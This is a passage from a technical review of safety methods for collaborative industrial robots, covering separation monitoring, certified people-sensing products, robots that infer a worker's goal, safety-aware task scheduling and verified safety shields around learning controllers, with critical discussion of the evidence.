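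| | Baseline | Method I | Method II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed (simulation) | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Waypoints reached (simulation) | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average speed as a share of planned speed (simulation) | 0.15 | – | 0.81 |
| Mean path error, simulation | – | 3.8 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Mean path error, real robot | – | 2.3 cm | 1.1 cm |

Method I completed the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. At a workbench, a missed waypoint could mean a screw that wasn't driven, so many of those laps might have produced nothing. Method II looks much more useful. It completed a lap every 19 seconds, compared with every six minutes for the baseline. Its path error was 63 percent lower than Method I's in simulation (the figure in the paper's abstract) and about 51 percent lower on the real robot.

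The nineteenfold gain in laps probably overstates the new method's advantage. The published settings give the baseline a fixed human speed of 1.6 metres per second, so it acts as if the worker were always walking toward the robot, even when the worker is standing still or leaving. ISO/TS 15066 requires that assumption only where the system does not monitor the worker's speed. Unlike the baseline, Method II uses the worker's measured speed and acceleration and may leave the path. Parma and colleagues did not test a controller that used measured speed alone, so how much the acceleration data contributed is unknown.

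The baseline's average speed and lap count are also hard to reconcile. If laps were proportional to average speed, 0.15 against 0.81 would give the baseline about 146 laps, but it completed only 41. Either something else limited its laps, or the two averages mean different things.

### Whether "compliant" is earned

None of the three measures in the simulation concerns safety. The researchers tuned their settings partly to minimise safety violations but give no count of violations for any controller. Their evidence on safety is a plot of part of one test on the real robot with live tracking.

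In parts of that plot, h is below zero while the arm is still moving toward the worker, which Parma and colleagues call "a potentially hazardous state". A negative value means that the predicted gap has fallen below 25 cm, not that the arm has touched the worker. The controller was already braking the arm or commanding it to move away, but the worker had moved faster than predicted and the arm could not reverse at once. They propose a larger C, which would lose some of the saved distance.

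They also conclude that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety". The mathematics does guarantee that h stays at or above zero, provided the worker moves as predicted and the arm can physically carry out the command that the barrier calls for. The plot shows what happens when those conditions aren't met.

Assuming constant acceleration works reasonably well for someone in mid-stride but poorly for someone about to start, stop or turn. A worker standing still has no speed or acceleration, so the controller predicts that the worker will stay still. At 1 metre per second, it then permits the same 0.60 metres as the naive guess above. New measurements soon correct the prediction, but the arm still takes 0.55 seconds to react and stop.

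Parma and colleagues rely on the 0.25-metre allowance to cover such errors. An ordinary reach across a bench, 25 cm in those 0.55 seconds, uses all of it. A change of mind can cause a larger error. Suppose a worker walks up at 1.6 metres per second and begins to slow at 3 metres per second squared. The controller predicts another 0.43 metres of travel. If the worker instead keeps walking at the original speed, the distance is 0.88 metres, and the error of 0.45 metres is nearly twice the allowance.

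The 25 cm allowance also has to cover the worker's hands, because the 18-point skeleton ends at the wrists and an adult's fingertips are some 18 cm farther out. It has to cover the standard's separate terms for errors in measured position too. That makes 25 cm look too small for a bench where people use their hands.

The control system's reliability is also a concern. In 0.0004 percent of cycles, about seven an hour, the solver found no solution within the 2 milliseconds available, and the arm repeated its previous command. One missed cycle hardly matters, since the arm moves only 2 mm in that time at 1 metre per second. For a safety function, though, someone would have to show how many cycles could fail in a row and what the arm would do if the computer crashed. The solver was a Python program on a desktop processor, which is normal for research but far short of performance level d.

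Hartmann and colleagues observe that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 ties speed and separation monitoring more explicitly to functional safety than the 2016 specification did. Integrators must also tell the user about stopping distances and the number of people involved. Parma and colleagues built a controller around a modified version of the standard's distance calculation, but they did not validate a complete installation, so their experiment doesn't establish compliance.

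An integrator could run Method II above a separate, certified monitor that assumed a worker speed of 1.6 metres per second. The worker would then be as safe as with the baseline, but the monitor would intervene whenever the separation was less than the full distance, and most of the extra laps would be lost. To keep them, the certified monitor itself would have to use more information about the worker.

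### What certified sensors can establish

Parma and colleagues credit a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices, IEC TS 61496-4-3, with opening the market to certified real-time tracking of people. The SR-1, a recent product from Sensory Robotics, monitors the space around an existing industrial robot using 3D time-of-flight sensing, which measures distance by how long light takes to return. The robot runs at full speed while the space is clear, slows as a person approaches and stops if the person comes too close.

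The company's press release, in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), reports certification under UL 1740, a North American safety standard for robots. It also reports validation to PL d, category 3, with a probability of dangerous failure of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure every 5.8 million hours. If the robot's own stop function had the 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ that ISO allows without a prescribed architecture, the combined probability would be 6.16 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is still within PL d and leaves some room for failures in the parts that connect the two.

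According to the University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026), a promotional article about a corporate partner, the certification covers whether the system can prevent physical harm and whether it fails safely when a sensor or controller breaks down. It doesn't determine how large the zone around a particular robot must be. The article describes the robot as stopping "instantly", but the UR10e in the example, moving at 1 metre per second, would travel another 0.35 metres. The integrator still has to measure reaction and braking for each robot and load. Replacing a fence around a fast robot may also save less floor space than expected, because the required separation at 2 metres per second is 2.87 metres.

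Three weeks after the SR-1 announcement, the sensor company Sonair launched ADAR One, an ultrasonic 3D sensor for mobile robots and industrial automation. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026) reports the company's claim that it is the first of its kind. That can be true only if the kind is defined narrowly, since the SR-1 and an older product, FreeMove, also do certified 3D monitoring. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* describes the sensor as an independent layer beneath a robot's cameras and AI, which it does not replace. The protection therefore stays on even if the AI is wrong about the worker.

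FreeMove predicts where the robot could move next and signals a stop if the robot is closer to a person than the protective separation distance, according to the vendor's page, *FreeMove® Advantages*. Engineers can put firm bounds on the robot's movements because its speed, load and brakes are known and testable. They have no such specifications for a person's next movement, so standards writers assumed a fast walk straight at the machine, and some researchers compute reachable sets, which cover every place a body could get to in the time available.

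A sensor's ability to detect people can be certified because a tester can put a test object in a known place and check whether the sensor reports it. A measurement of walking speed is harder to certify, but the tester can still compare it with the true speed at that moment. A prediction can't be checked until half a second later, and by then the worker may have done something they hadn't yet decided to do when the robot made the prediction. The SR-1 is certified for sensing and stopping. Sensory Robotics is developing motion prediction, based on work by two University of Cincinnati engineers, for another platform, SR-Insight.

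Even classifying what the sensor sees brings back some of this difficulty. Vehicles and other robots also enter the robot's space to deliver parts, and a monitor that could tell them from people would cause fewer needless stops. But a monitor that lets vehicles come closer than people has to be right every time it classifies something as a vehicle, and a person pushing a cart is hard to classify.

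### Learning from workers before setting the zone

Engineers can use observed behaviour without relying on it for protection. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, put depth cameras in two working factory cells for several shifts. The cameras only recorded where people went and whether they were working at the cell or passing by, while the existing laser scanners continued to protect the workers.

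The researchers then replayed those movements against several possible protective fields, each large enough under the usual formula, assuming a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. A large field allows the robot to move fast, but passers-by often step into it and stop the arm. Shrinking the field reduces these stops but requires slower movement or harder braking, which a heavy arm or its workpiece may not tolerate. The software recommended the field that would minimise lost production time.

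For one cell, it recommended cutting the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. With the UR10e values from the worked example, the shorter distance would lower the permitted speed from 1.21 to 0.96 metres per second. The robot would move a fifth more slowly but stop less often. Productivity rose by an average of 9 percent, but Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative because they come from only two cells and non-disclosure agreements kept the full data private.

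This gain is modest compared with the laboratory results. The same paper cites an earlier system that resized its zones during operation and cut task time by up to 60.8 percent compared with a static zone, under idealised sensing. But in the factory cells, a tracking error could at worst produce a poor recommendation. A safety engineer reviewed each proposal, and any new field had to go through the normal risk assessment and acceptance tests before the robot used it.

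Even so, the researchers found no customers beyond the two companies. Managers worried about data protection and were reluctant to reconsider a safety concept that had already been approved. Bajrami and colleagues suggest choosing the field at the planning stage, before a design has been accepted. They would also like the field to adapt while the robot is running, but the cameras and the software that interprets their images would then need a safety rating.

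## Robots that infer a worker's goal and choose their next task

When a robot uses its guess about a worker's goal only to choose its next task, the obvious result of a wrong guess is a wasted trip. Whether a wrong guess causes other problems depends on how the robot makes its guess and what it does with it.

### From observed actions to a probable goal

To infer a worker's goal, a robot needs a list of possible goals, a model of how people pursue each one, and a rule for combining the model with its observations. For the model, *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) uses a "policy bank", a collection of ways someone might reach each goal. Suppose workers build two gearboxes, A and B, and the bank contains ten ways of assembling each. If a bearing comes next in eight of the ways of building A but only two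 of the ways of building B, a worker is four times as likely to pick up a bearing next when building A as when building B.

The rule is Bayes' rule. If b is the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to a goal, the new belief in A is:

P(action | A) × b(A) / [P(action | A) × b(A) + P(action | B) × b(B)]

From even odds, one bearing raises the probability of gearbox A to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.8. Suppose every later action also favours one gearbox by a factor of four, and the worker finds a crack in A's housing after two actions and switches to B.

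| Observation | Odds, A to B | Belief in A | Belief in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First action toward A | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second action toward A | 16 to 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| First action toward B | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second action toward B | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Third action toward B | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The robot must observe three actions toward B before it assigns B a probability of 0.8. After the first, it still rates A as more likely and may fetch the wrong part. The delay grows with the number of earlier actions toward A. After ten of those, the robot would need to observe eleven toward B to reach 0.8.

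The usual remedy is to include in the model a small chance that the goal changes between observations. If that chance is 1 percent, the belief in A never rises above about 0.997, and four contrary actions are enough however long the worker has been building A. A larger chance would make the robot respond faster, but it would also make the robot more likely to mistake a stray movement for a change of goal.

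*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applies this remedy to an assembly task in which a person lines up pairs of electrical connectors and a UR5e arm pushes them together. Cameras track the person's right wrist, and 30 times a second the software updates the probability that the hand is heading for each of four assembly positions, the parts area and the robot's gripper. The software assumes a 99 percent chance that the goal stays the same from one update to the next. This implies a new goal about every 3.3 seconds, which is plausible for someone going back and forth to fetch parts. To avoid reacting to every passing hand, the robot counts a position as the person's goal only after its probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds.

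Only tests with people can show how often the robot's guess is wrong. A belief of 0.94 does not mean an error rate of 6 percent, because the belief depends on the robot's assumptions. If the true factor in the gearbox example were two instead of four, the same two actions would justify a belief of only 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that their first movement model made the beliefs swing too sharply, so they loosened it. The belief also depends on the list of goals, because Bayes' rule divides all the belief among the goals on it. A worker who bends down for a dropped bearing is building neither A nor B, but the robot will still favour one of the two.

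### Recognising a change of mind

Letting old evidence fade has a drawback when goals overlap, because some of what the worker has already done may still be useful. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which past actions still count. They used cooking as the test task, with 30 recipes that share many steps. A person and a robot take turns, and only the person knows the recipe.

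The robot keeps track of up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe. When a new action fits none of them, the robot infers that the goal has changed. It then drops past actions one at a time, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest and the new action could all belong to one recipe. To choose its next action, it looks three actions ahead and prefers actions that serve many of the remaining recipes. Since nobody may repeat an action, this uses up the general actions and leaves the person with more specific ones, which reveal more about the goal.

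The researchers ran simulated people through all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, three times each. Some never switched recipes, some switched once at a random point, and some switched and also had a 10 percent chance of a mistake at every step. The researchers mainly compared the new method with a recursive Bayesian filter, which allows for changing goals but uses only a short history. They also tested two methods that assumed fixed goals. After a switch, the new method found the right recipe sooner than the others and wasted fewer steps. When the goal stayed fixed, it had little advantage over the Bayesian filter, and both usually stopped guessing wrongly about halfway through.

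The study had no outside participants. In the one physical demonstration, a member of the research team switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait and announced each action aloud, so the robot didn't have to recognise actions from video. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The Bayesian filter did not reliably detect the change until the final step.

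This is reasonable evidence that sorting through past actions helps when goals overlap, but little evidence of how the method would perform in a factory. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to plan each action, and a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3 to 8 metres in that time. The method also can't detect a change of goal until the worker does something that the old goal doesn't explain. If gearboxes A and B begin with the same four parts, the robot can't detect a change from one to the other while the worker is still on those parts.

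### Asking the worker, or prompting them

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that can also ask questions to infer a person's goal, without relying on a fixed list of goals. The person states a loose preference, such as a quick or healthy meal, and a language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions so far. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question and then falls.

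In 967 simulated runs, the robot averaged 4.90 mistakes per run when it asked no questions. With about two questions per run and the larger of two language models, the average fell to 3.12, compared with 11.40 to 13.44 for the alternatives. But when the researchers gave the robot all 30 recipes and the known ways of making them, it averaged 0.12 mistakes without questions and none with them. A factory usually has a list of its products and assembly steps, so it would gain little from open-ended inference, which also delayed each step by 12 to 14 seconds in three trials with a real robot. The researchers assumed in all of these runs that the goal never changed.

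The 2026 paper focuses on getting people to reveal their goals through their actions. The robot steers toward situations where different goals call for different next actions. In simulated cooking tasks averaging 18.7 steps, this added 0.70 unnecessary steps, compared with 7.02 to 11.0 for three other methods. The simulated people made no mistakes and never changed their minds. In the physical trials, a researcher again played the human partner.

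At the gearbox bench, a robot like this might fetch the screws that both gearboxes need and leave the worker to reach for the bearing or the seal. Its choice of task would then affect where the worker's hands go. An integrator who had watched people at the bench before the robot began choosing tasks this way might wrongly predict where workers will reach.

### Choosing the task that the safety system will slow least

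A robot can choose its next task by predicting how much the safety system would slow its arm during each option, which is simpler than predicting the worker's goal. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) trained a network to make this prediction in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. They didn't change the safety system, and they assumed that the scheduling software couldn't see its settings. This is often the case in practice, because manufacturers hide the settings or because different people assess the risks and program the robot.

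The scheduler can observe only the speed factor, which is 1 at full speed and 0 when the arm has stopped. During training, the robot chose tasks at random. Ten times a second, a computer recorded where the robot and the worker were, where each was going, and the speed factor. The network learned to predict the average factor over the next 14 seconds, roughly the length of one task. Many safety systems reduce speed in fixed steps, so the software counted the steps in the recorded data and gave the network's last hidden layer one unit for each.

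Once trained, the network predicts a speed factor for every available task, and a "greedy" scheduler picks the task with the highest factor. A second version looks further ahead by simulating random sequences of robot tasks and worker destinations, then picks the starting task whose sequences do best on average.

In the physical trial, a UR5e arm placed small items in four boxes while an operator packed, inspected and refilled in three areas around it. The team trained the network on about 90 minutes of data. In one variant, someone replaced each box as soon as it was full. In the other, the boxes stayed until all four were full, so the robot had fewer boxes to choose from as each one filled.

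| How the robot chose the next box | Time per task, boxes replaced one by one | Average speed factor, boxes replaced one by one | Time per task, boxes replaced together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 24.7 s | 0.60 | 24.9 s |
| In a fixed order | 26.8 s | 0.55 | 27.1 s |
| Farthest from the operator now | 24.5 s | 0.60 | 25.1 s |
| Greedy, using the network | 18.6 s | 0.74 | 20.2 s |
| Simulated sequences, using the network | 20.3 s | 0.72 | 20.7 s |

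The greedy scheduler cut the time per task by about 25 percent in the first variant and 19 percent in the second. Choosing the box farthest from the operator was no better than choosing at random, because the operator had often moved by the time the arm got there. The gains are large, but the result for the first variant comes from a single 25-minute run of each method.

However, the operator pressed a button at the start of each operation, so the robot did not have to infer what the operator was doing. The trial therefore shows what a robot can gain from knowing the current operation, but a camera-based system would sometimes misidentify it. Faroni and colleagues plan to replace the button with automatic recognition. They also warn that the method suits structured work, in which people repeat their operations in much the same way.

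In a separate simulation, the greedy scheduler took longer per task when its network was trained on wrong information about the safety system. Without such errors it needed 17.7 seconds per task, compared with 20.1 for random choice. Its time rose to 18.7 seconds when the researchers trained the network on a safety system with three speed steps instead of the actual five, and to 19.3 when they trained it on distances that were 20 percent too large.

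The errors made the task take 6 and 9 percent longer but did not reduce protection, because the safety system still sets the speed from the measured distance. If the network predicts a clear path to the third box and the worker turns up there, the arm slows down and the task takes longer.

### When a wrong guess costs more than time

That reassurance depends on the safety system detecting the worker. Suppose a scanner misses anyone who kneels behind the third box. The training data will then show the arm running at full speed near a kneeling worker, as if the space were empty. The network will learn that the third box is a fast choice when a worker is kneeling behind it, and the scheduler will send the arm there more often than random choice would, which can increase the worker's exposure to the blind spot.

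The robot's prediction of the worker's goal and its protection of the worker can also fail together. In *Human intention recognition by deep LSTM and transformer networks*, Mavsar, Simonič and Ude (2025) tested a Franka robot arm that works with a person to insert copper rings into four slots in an industrial cell for making car starters. A neural network predicts which slot the person is reaching for from the path of their index finger. If the predicted slot is the robot's own target or next to it, the arm switches to the farthest slot in mid-movement. A separate rule slows the arm when its gripper is within 30 cm of the person's hand and stops it at 5 cm.

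That rule overrides the prediction, but it gets the hand's position from the same camera. Mavsar and colleagues note that the arm can block the camera's view of the hand, which would leave the rule without a position to act on. Five centimetres is also far too short a distance to protect a worker by separation, since a hand reaching at 2 metres per second covers it in a fortieth of a second. The arm's compliant control would soften a collision, but a factory would still need a safety function independent of this system.

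Switching paths in mid-movement also makes the arm harder to assess. The researchers taught it four paths, one to each slot, and an integrator could assess those one by one. But the arm can leave any path at any point, and the smooth curve it takes to the next path need not follow either one. Contact measurements on the four taught paths don't cover these curves. Early predictions are often wrong, so the arm may change course more than once during a single reach.

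In the connector task, a wrong guess about the person's intent can send the arm toward their hand. The arm normally steers away from the wrist, but if the estimated probability that the person wants to guide it by hand stays above 0.9 for more than half a second, the software moves the gripper toward the wrist instead. Huang and colleagues show two cases where it did so by mistake. In one, the person reached for the robot because they thought an assembly had failed, then withdrew. In the other, the person's hand passed the gripper on its way to another part.

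A second check can detect such mistakes, but the arm turns back only after the estimated probability of another goal has stayed above 0.8 for more than a second. At 0.2 metres per second, the arm could travel 20 cm toward the hand in that time. The researchers limited the arm to 30 percent of its maximum speed. Force limits could keep an unwanted touch tolerable. Speed and separation monitoring would stop the arm before it reached the hand, which would prevent the mistake but also rule out hand guidance.

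At the gearbox bench, when the robot acts can matter as much as whether it guesses correctly. Suppose it correctly infers that the worker will need the housing next, but brings it while the worker is still pressing in a bearing. The monitor stops the arm in time, leaving the housing hanging over the work. The worker may let go of the half-seated bearing to take the housing, or pull back in surprise and hit a fixture. Even a formally verified stopping layer would not prevent this if it checked only the robot's movements, because the robot stopped as it should.

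### Which of these robots learn while they work

Most of these systems change their behaviour during use without changing their models.

| System | What changes during use | Online learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking with changed goals | Belief about the recipe, and which past actions count | No |
| Cooking with prompts to reveal the goal | Belief about the recipe | No |
| Cooking with open-ended goals | Beliefs, and the list of goals itself | No |
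| Connector assembly | Belief about where the hand is going | No |
| Car-starter assembly | Predicted slot | No |
| Safety-aware scheduling | Predicted slowdown for each task | No; engineers retrain the network after changes |
| Painting with a personal model of the worker (RAPIDDS) | Expected task times and hand paths; networks retrain after every cycle | Yes |

The open-ended system can propose goals that no tester thought of, even though its language model's parameters don't change. Testers therefore have no fixed set of behaviours to check.

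*Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah, 2026) presents RAPIDDS, the only system here that learns online. In the paper's task, a person clamps a workpiece while a robot mixes paint from trays on the left and right, and either can then apply the paint. RAPIDDS starts with data from other people. After each cycle, it updates its model of how long this person takes and where their hands go, and retrains its networks in a few seconds. It then plans the next cycle to save time and keep its distance from the person.

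In a study with 32 people, robots that learned participants' hand paths had a significantly lower measured penalty for close proximity. Participants preferred the versions that learned and reported that the robot got in their way less. The researchers had trained half the participants to clamp the workpiece with the left hand and half with the right, so the habits were clear and stable.

The robot has to commit to a mixing order before it has learned which hand someone uses, and it may come uncomfortably close. How it handles this uncertainty depends on how much weight the designers give to distance over speed. In the researchers' demonstrations, the robot got in the way in the first cycle with a weight of 12, while with a weight of 25 it took a slower path around the person. At 85, it waited until the person had finished.

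With the higher weights, the robot drops these precautions once it has learned the habit. Cuellar and colleagues assume that people behave consistently and acknowledge that fatigue may change how they work. A change of shift could have the same effect. If a right-handed worker takes over from a left-handed one and nobody tells the system, the robot will follow the left-handed plan at full pace, although it would have waited for a worker it had no data on.

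## A verified stopping layer around a learning robot

A robot may still be following its plan for the last shift's left-handed worker when a right-handed worker takes over, so the new worker needs protection that doesn't depend on the plan. A safety shield is a separate layer that can provide this protection by checking each intended movement and replacing it with a safe stop if the check fails. SARA shield, from the Technical University of Munich, is a well-documented example for robot arms. Its developers call it certifiable, which doesn't mean it has been certified.

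### Checking each movement before it starts

In the predecessor, *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) put a shield around an arm controlled by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The system ran only in simulation. This kind of learner has to try bad movements to find out that they are bad, and a large penalty for collisions did not solve the problem.

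The learner proposed new target positions for the joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield ran every 4 milliseconds and went through four steps:

1. It took the next 4 milliseconds of movement toward the target.
2. It added a failsafe trajectory, a braking manoeuvre that keeps the arm on the same path and ends in a complete stop.
3. It computed the space the arm would sweep through before stopping, and every place that each part of the person's body could reach in that time.
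4. If the two did not overlap, the arm made the movement. Otherwise it carried out the last braking manoeuvre that had passed the check.

The third step, reachability analysis, calculates where the person could move, without guessing what they want. Thumm and Althoff assumed only that no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second, so a hand must be inside a sphere whose radius grows by 2 mm every millisecond. The shield encloses body parts and robot links in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), which a computer can quickly test for overlap. Each check took about half a millisecond.

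The sphere's size depends on the brakes. The simulated joints turned at up to 2 radians per second and could brake at 10 radians per second squared in an emergency, five times the normal limit. A stop from full speed then takes a little over 0.2 seconds, during which a hand can travel about 45 cm. With normal braking, the stop would take more than 1.1 seconds and the sphere would grow to over 2 metres, so the arm could hardly move with anyone at the bench.

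### Why the guarantee survives learning

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Before the arm moves, the shield verifies the first step and a stop that follows it. During that step, the shield checks the second step and its stop. If the check passes, the arm continues and again has a verified stop available. If the check fails, the arm uses the stop the shield verified with the current step and returns to rest, and the same argument applies from there.

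The older stop is still valid after the person moves, because its check covered everywhere the person could get to before the arm came to rest.

The arm makes only movements that pass the shield's test, whether the learner is well trained, untrained or broken. Online learning can therefore change what the robot proposes without changing the test. An integrator could validate the shield once instead of after every update, provided that the learner can't alter the shield's settings and that those settings still match the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings.

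Thumm and Althoff's training runs illustrate this because the controller was changing throughout. Each run had 6,000 episodes and used recorded movements of a person who walks up to the table and uses a wrench. When the goals were random, the unshielded learner had dangerous collisions with the person in about 20 percent of episodes, and the shielded learner had none. In a second experiment, where the person stood in the direct path, the unshielded learner collided in almost every episode in the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. The shielded learner again had no dangerous collisions, and it learned to go around the person, which the unshielded learner never did.

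Even with the shield, the robot often failed to reach its target. With random goals, both learners succeeded only about 65 percent of the time. About 25 percent of the shielded episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way. The remaining 10 percent ended when the person walked into the stopped robot, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

### Allowing contact

Stopping before every contact rules out tasks such as handing over a part. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated training tasks, included a version of the shield that slowed the arm to 5 mm per second before it touched anyone. The full SARA shield, which followed in 2024, allows much faster contact as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below a limit. For every robot link and body part, one of three conditions must hold throughout the movement:

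- the two cannot touch;
- they can touch but the person cannot be trapped, and the energy is below the limit for unconstrained contact;
- the person could be trapped, and the energy is below the limit for constrained contact.

The arm can trap a body part against a fixed object or between two of its own links. The shield rules this out if the body part can't reach the gap, the gap is too wide, or the arm's surface is moving away from the object. It also ignores pairs of links that can't pinch anyone because of the robot's design. If both hands could be in the same gap, it adds their widths and applies the lower of their limits.

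The table gives the limits for a hand and the corresponding speeds for the gearbox arm, assuming it hits like a 12 kg mass.

| Shape of the tool | Limit, trapped hand | Speed | Limit, free hand | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J | 0.29 m/s | 0.49 J | 0.29 m/s |
| Wedge | 0.05 J | 0.09 m/s | 2.0 J | 0.58 m/s |
| Sharp corner | 0.02 J | 0.06 m/s | 0.375 J | 0.25 m/s |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 J | 0.14 m/s | 0.9 J | 0.39 m/s |

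The speed limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is twice the limit for a blunt object. The blunt-object limits are the ISO limits, which are based on the onset of pain, while the sharp-object limits are based on visible injuries to pigs' feet in laboratory tests, which can't measure pain. Contact with a wedge that counts as safe could therefore hurt considerably more than safe contact with a padded gripper.

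The limit for blunt contact is also cautious because SARA shield counts all the robot's kinetic energy, not just the small share that compresses a free hand.

### How much movement the shield preserves

To compare SARA shield with other methods, its developers recorded six people doing five tasks for three minutes each, within reach of a stopped Schunk arm. The tasks were stacking blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws with an Allen key, and assembling two robot modules. They then simulated a pick-and-place movement against the recordings and measured how much of its path the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no protection.

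| Method | Path completed, blunt tool | Path completed, sharp tool |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4% | 80.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as constrained | 82.3% | 82.3% |
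| SARA shield | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The fixed stopping zone is a poor benchmark because the tasks took place inside it. SARA shield beat its closest competitor, the reflected-mass method, by 9 to 12 percentage points. The reflected-mass method assumes that the person stands still, so its guarantee is also weaker.

Distinguishing constrained from unconstrained contact raised the figure for blunt tools from 82.3 to 92.6 percent. This is hard to explain, because the published limits for blunt tools are the same for both kinds of contact. The gain for sharp tools makes more sense, because their limits for the hand differ by a factor of 8 to 40.

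People may also move differently when the arm beside them is running. In a trial with the real arm moving and the tool set as a sharp corner, SARA shield completed 93.7 percent of the path, against 55.9 percent for the method that stops at the last moment. This was close to the simulated result.

The team tested the contact limits separately. For constrained contact, the arm hit a force-measuring instrument 100 times, covering four tool shapes and five body parts, and never exceeded the permitted force. No standard sets force limits for sharp tools, so the researchers calculated them from their own energy limits. The limit for a corner against a hand is about 55 newtons, below the average of 78 newtons at which a corner cut chicken skin. The tests are good evidence that the arm keeps to its limits, but not that the limits prevent cuts. The researchers entered the position of the body part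 manually, so the tests did not involve tracking a person.

The evidence on unconstrained contact is weaker. The arm hit a pendulum 145 times with energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules, and the pendulum never swung high enough to have gained more energy than the limit. The researchers concluded that the arm's energy had also been below the limit, but that doesn't follow, because the arm may have had more energy than it transferred. Using pendulums about as heavy as the arm's 4.3 kg reflected mass reduces the problem, because an ideal elastic collision between equal masses transfers all the energy. However, the researchers suspected that their faster collisions weren't elastic.

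### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof requires a known upper bound on the error and delay in measuring the person. In the laboratory, motion capture supplied the measurements. On a factory floor, the housing might hide a hand from the cameras for half a second, and the bound would fail while the hand was close to the arm. Safety-rated equipment can meet the requirement for the version that always stops. Thumm and Althoff note that their shield also works with light curtains, although the robot then moves more cautiously. The contact version requires the location of each body part. An integrator without certified body tracking could apply the limit for the face, 0.11 joules, to everyone within reach. With a blunt tool, the 12 kg arm could then move at about 0.14 metres per second.

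No equipment can enforce the assumption about human speed. The contact version assumes at most 1.6 metres per second for every body part, although the standard it cites gives 2.0 for a reaching hand. It also assumes that people don't move into harmful contact themselves, so its energy check leaves out the person's own speed. Suppose the arm moves at 0.52 metres per second, which keeps it within the 1.6-joule limit for the chest, and a worker walks into it at 1.6 metres per second. By the contact formula, about 21 joules would go into compressing the chest, 13 times the limit. Walking into a stopped arm would also exceed the limit, so the excess can't reasonably be attributed entirely to the shield. But the proof excludes the foreseeable case of a worker who turns around without looking.

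Robot dynamics are the easiest part to check, because engineers can measure the arm's braking and how closely it follows commands. Keeping the model up to date is harder. If the arm picks up a 5 kg part when the shield expects 2 kg, it carries a quarter more energy at the same speed than the shield assumes. A robot that chooses its own parts would need a reliable way to report their weight and shape to the shield. The shield also relies on a map of fixed objects, so a trolley parked beside the bench creates a place where the arm could trap someone that isn't on the map.

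The injury limits are the weakest part of SARA shield. It applies results from pigs' feet to human hands, arms and chests. Kirschner and colleagues, who ran the unconstrained tests, called them exploratory and could not tell whether the imprints would have become bruises in a living person. For a sharp corner that hits a face that is free to move, the shield uses the 0.11-joule limit for blunt contact, which seems far too high if the corner hits an eye.

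The energy check also covers only the first impact. If the arm keeps pressing, a force sensor on the tool has to detect it. In the experiments, a simple program reacted within 100 milliseconds. At the gearbox bench, that sensor and program would also be a safety function.

Finally, the software has to implement the mathematics correctly. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a runtime monitor with machine-checked correctness proofs, written in the proof language Lean 4. The monitor assigns a risk level to the current situation and selects the matching response. Such proofs can eliminate a class of programming errors, but they don't ensure that the sensor readings are correct. The case study demonstrates the monitor in seven chosen states, from a robot working alone to an emergency, but doesn't test it in a factory.

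### From a proof to a performance level

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) tried to replace motion-capture markers with cameras and to estimate how often the camera-based system would fail dangerously. Their software locates 13 points on the body and surrounds each with a margin based on past errors. They replayed failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated robot and counted how many led to a collision that the shield would have missed.

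The fixed assumption of 2 metres per second resulted in no such collisions and an estimated upper bound of 1.62 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Learned motion prediction reduced the typical space reserved for the person by a factor of 7.6, but led to four collisions and raised the bound to 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. Both bounds fall within the PL d band, but only the first meets ISO's stricter limit for designs without category 3. Neither includes hardware faults.

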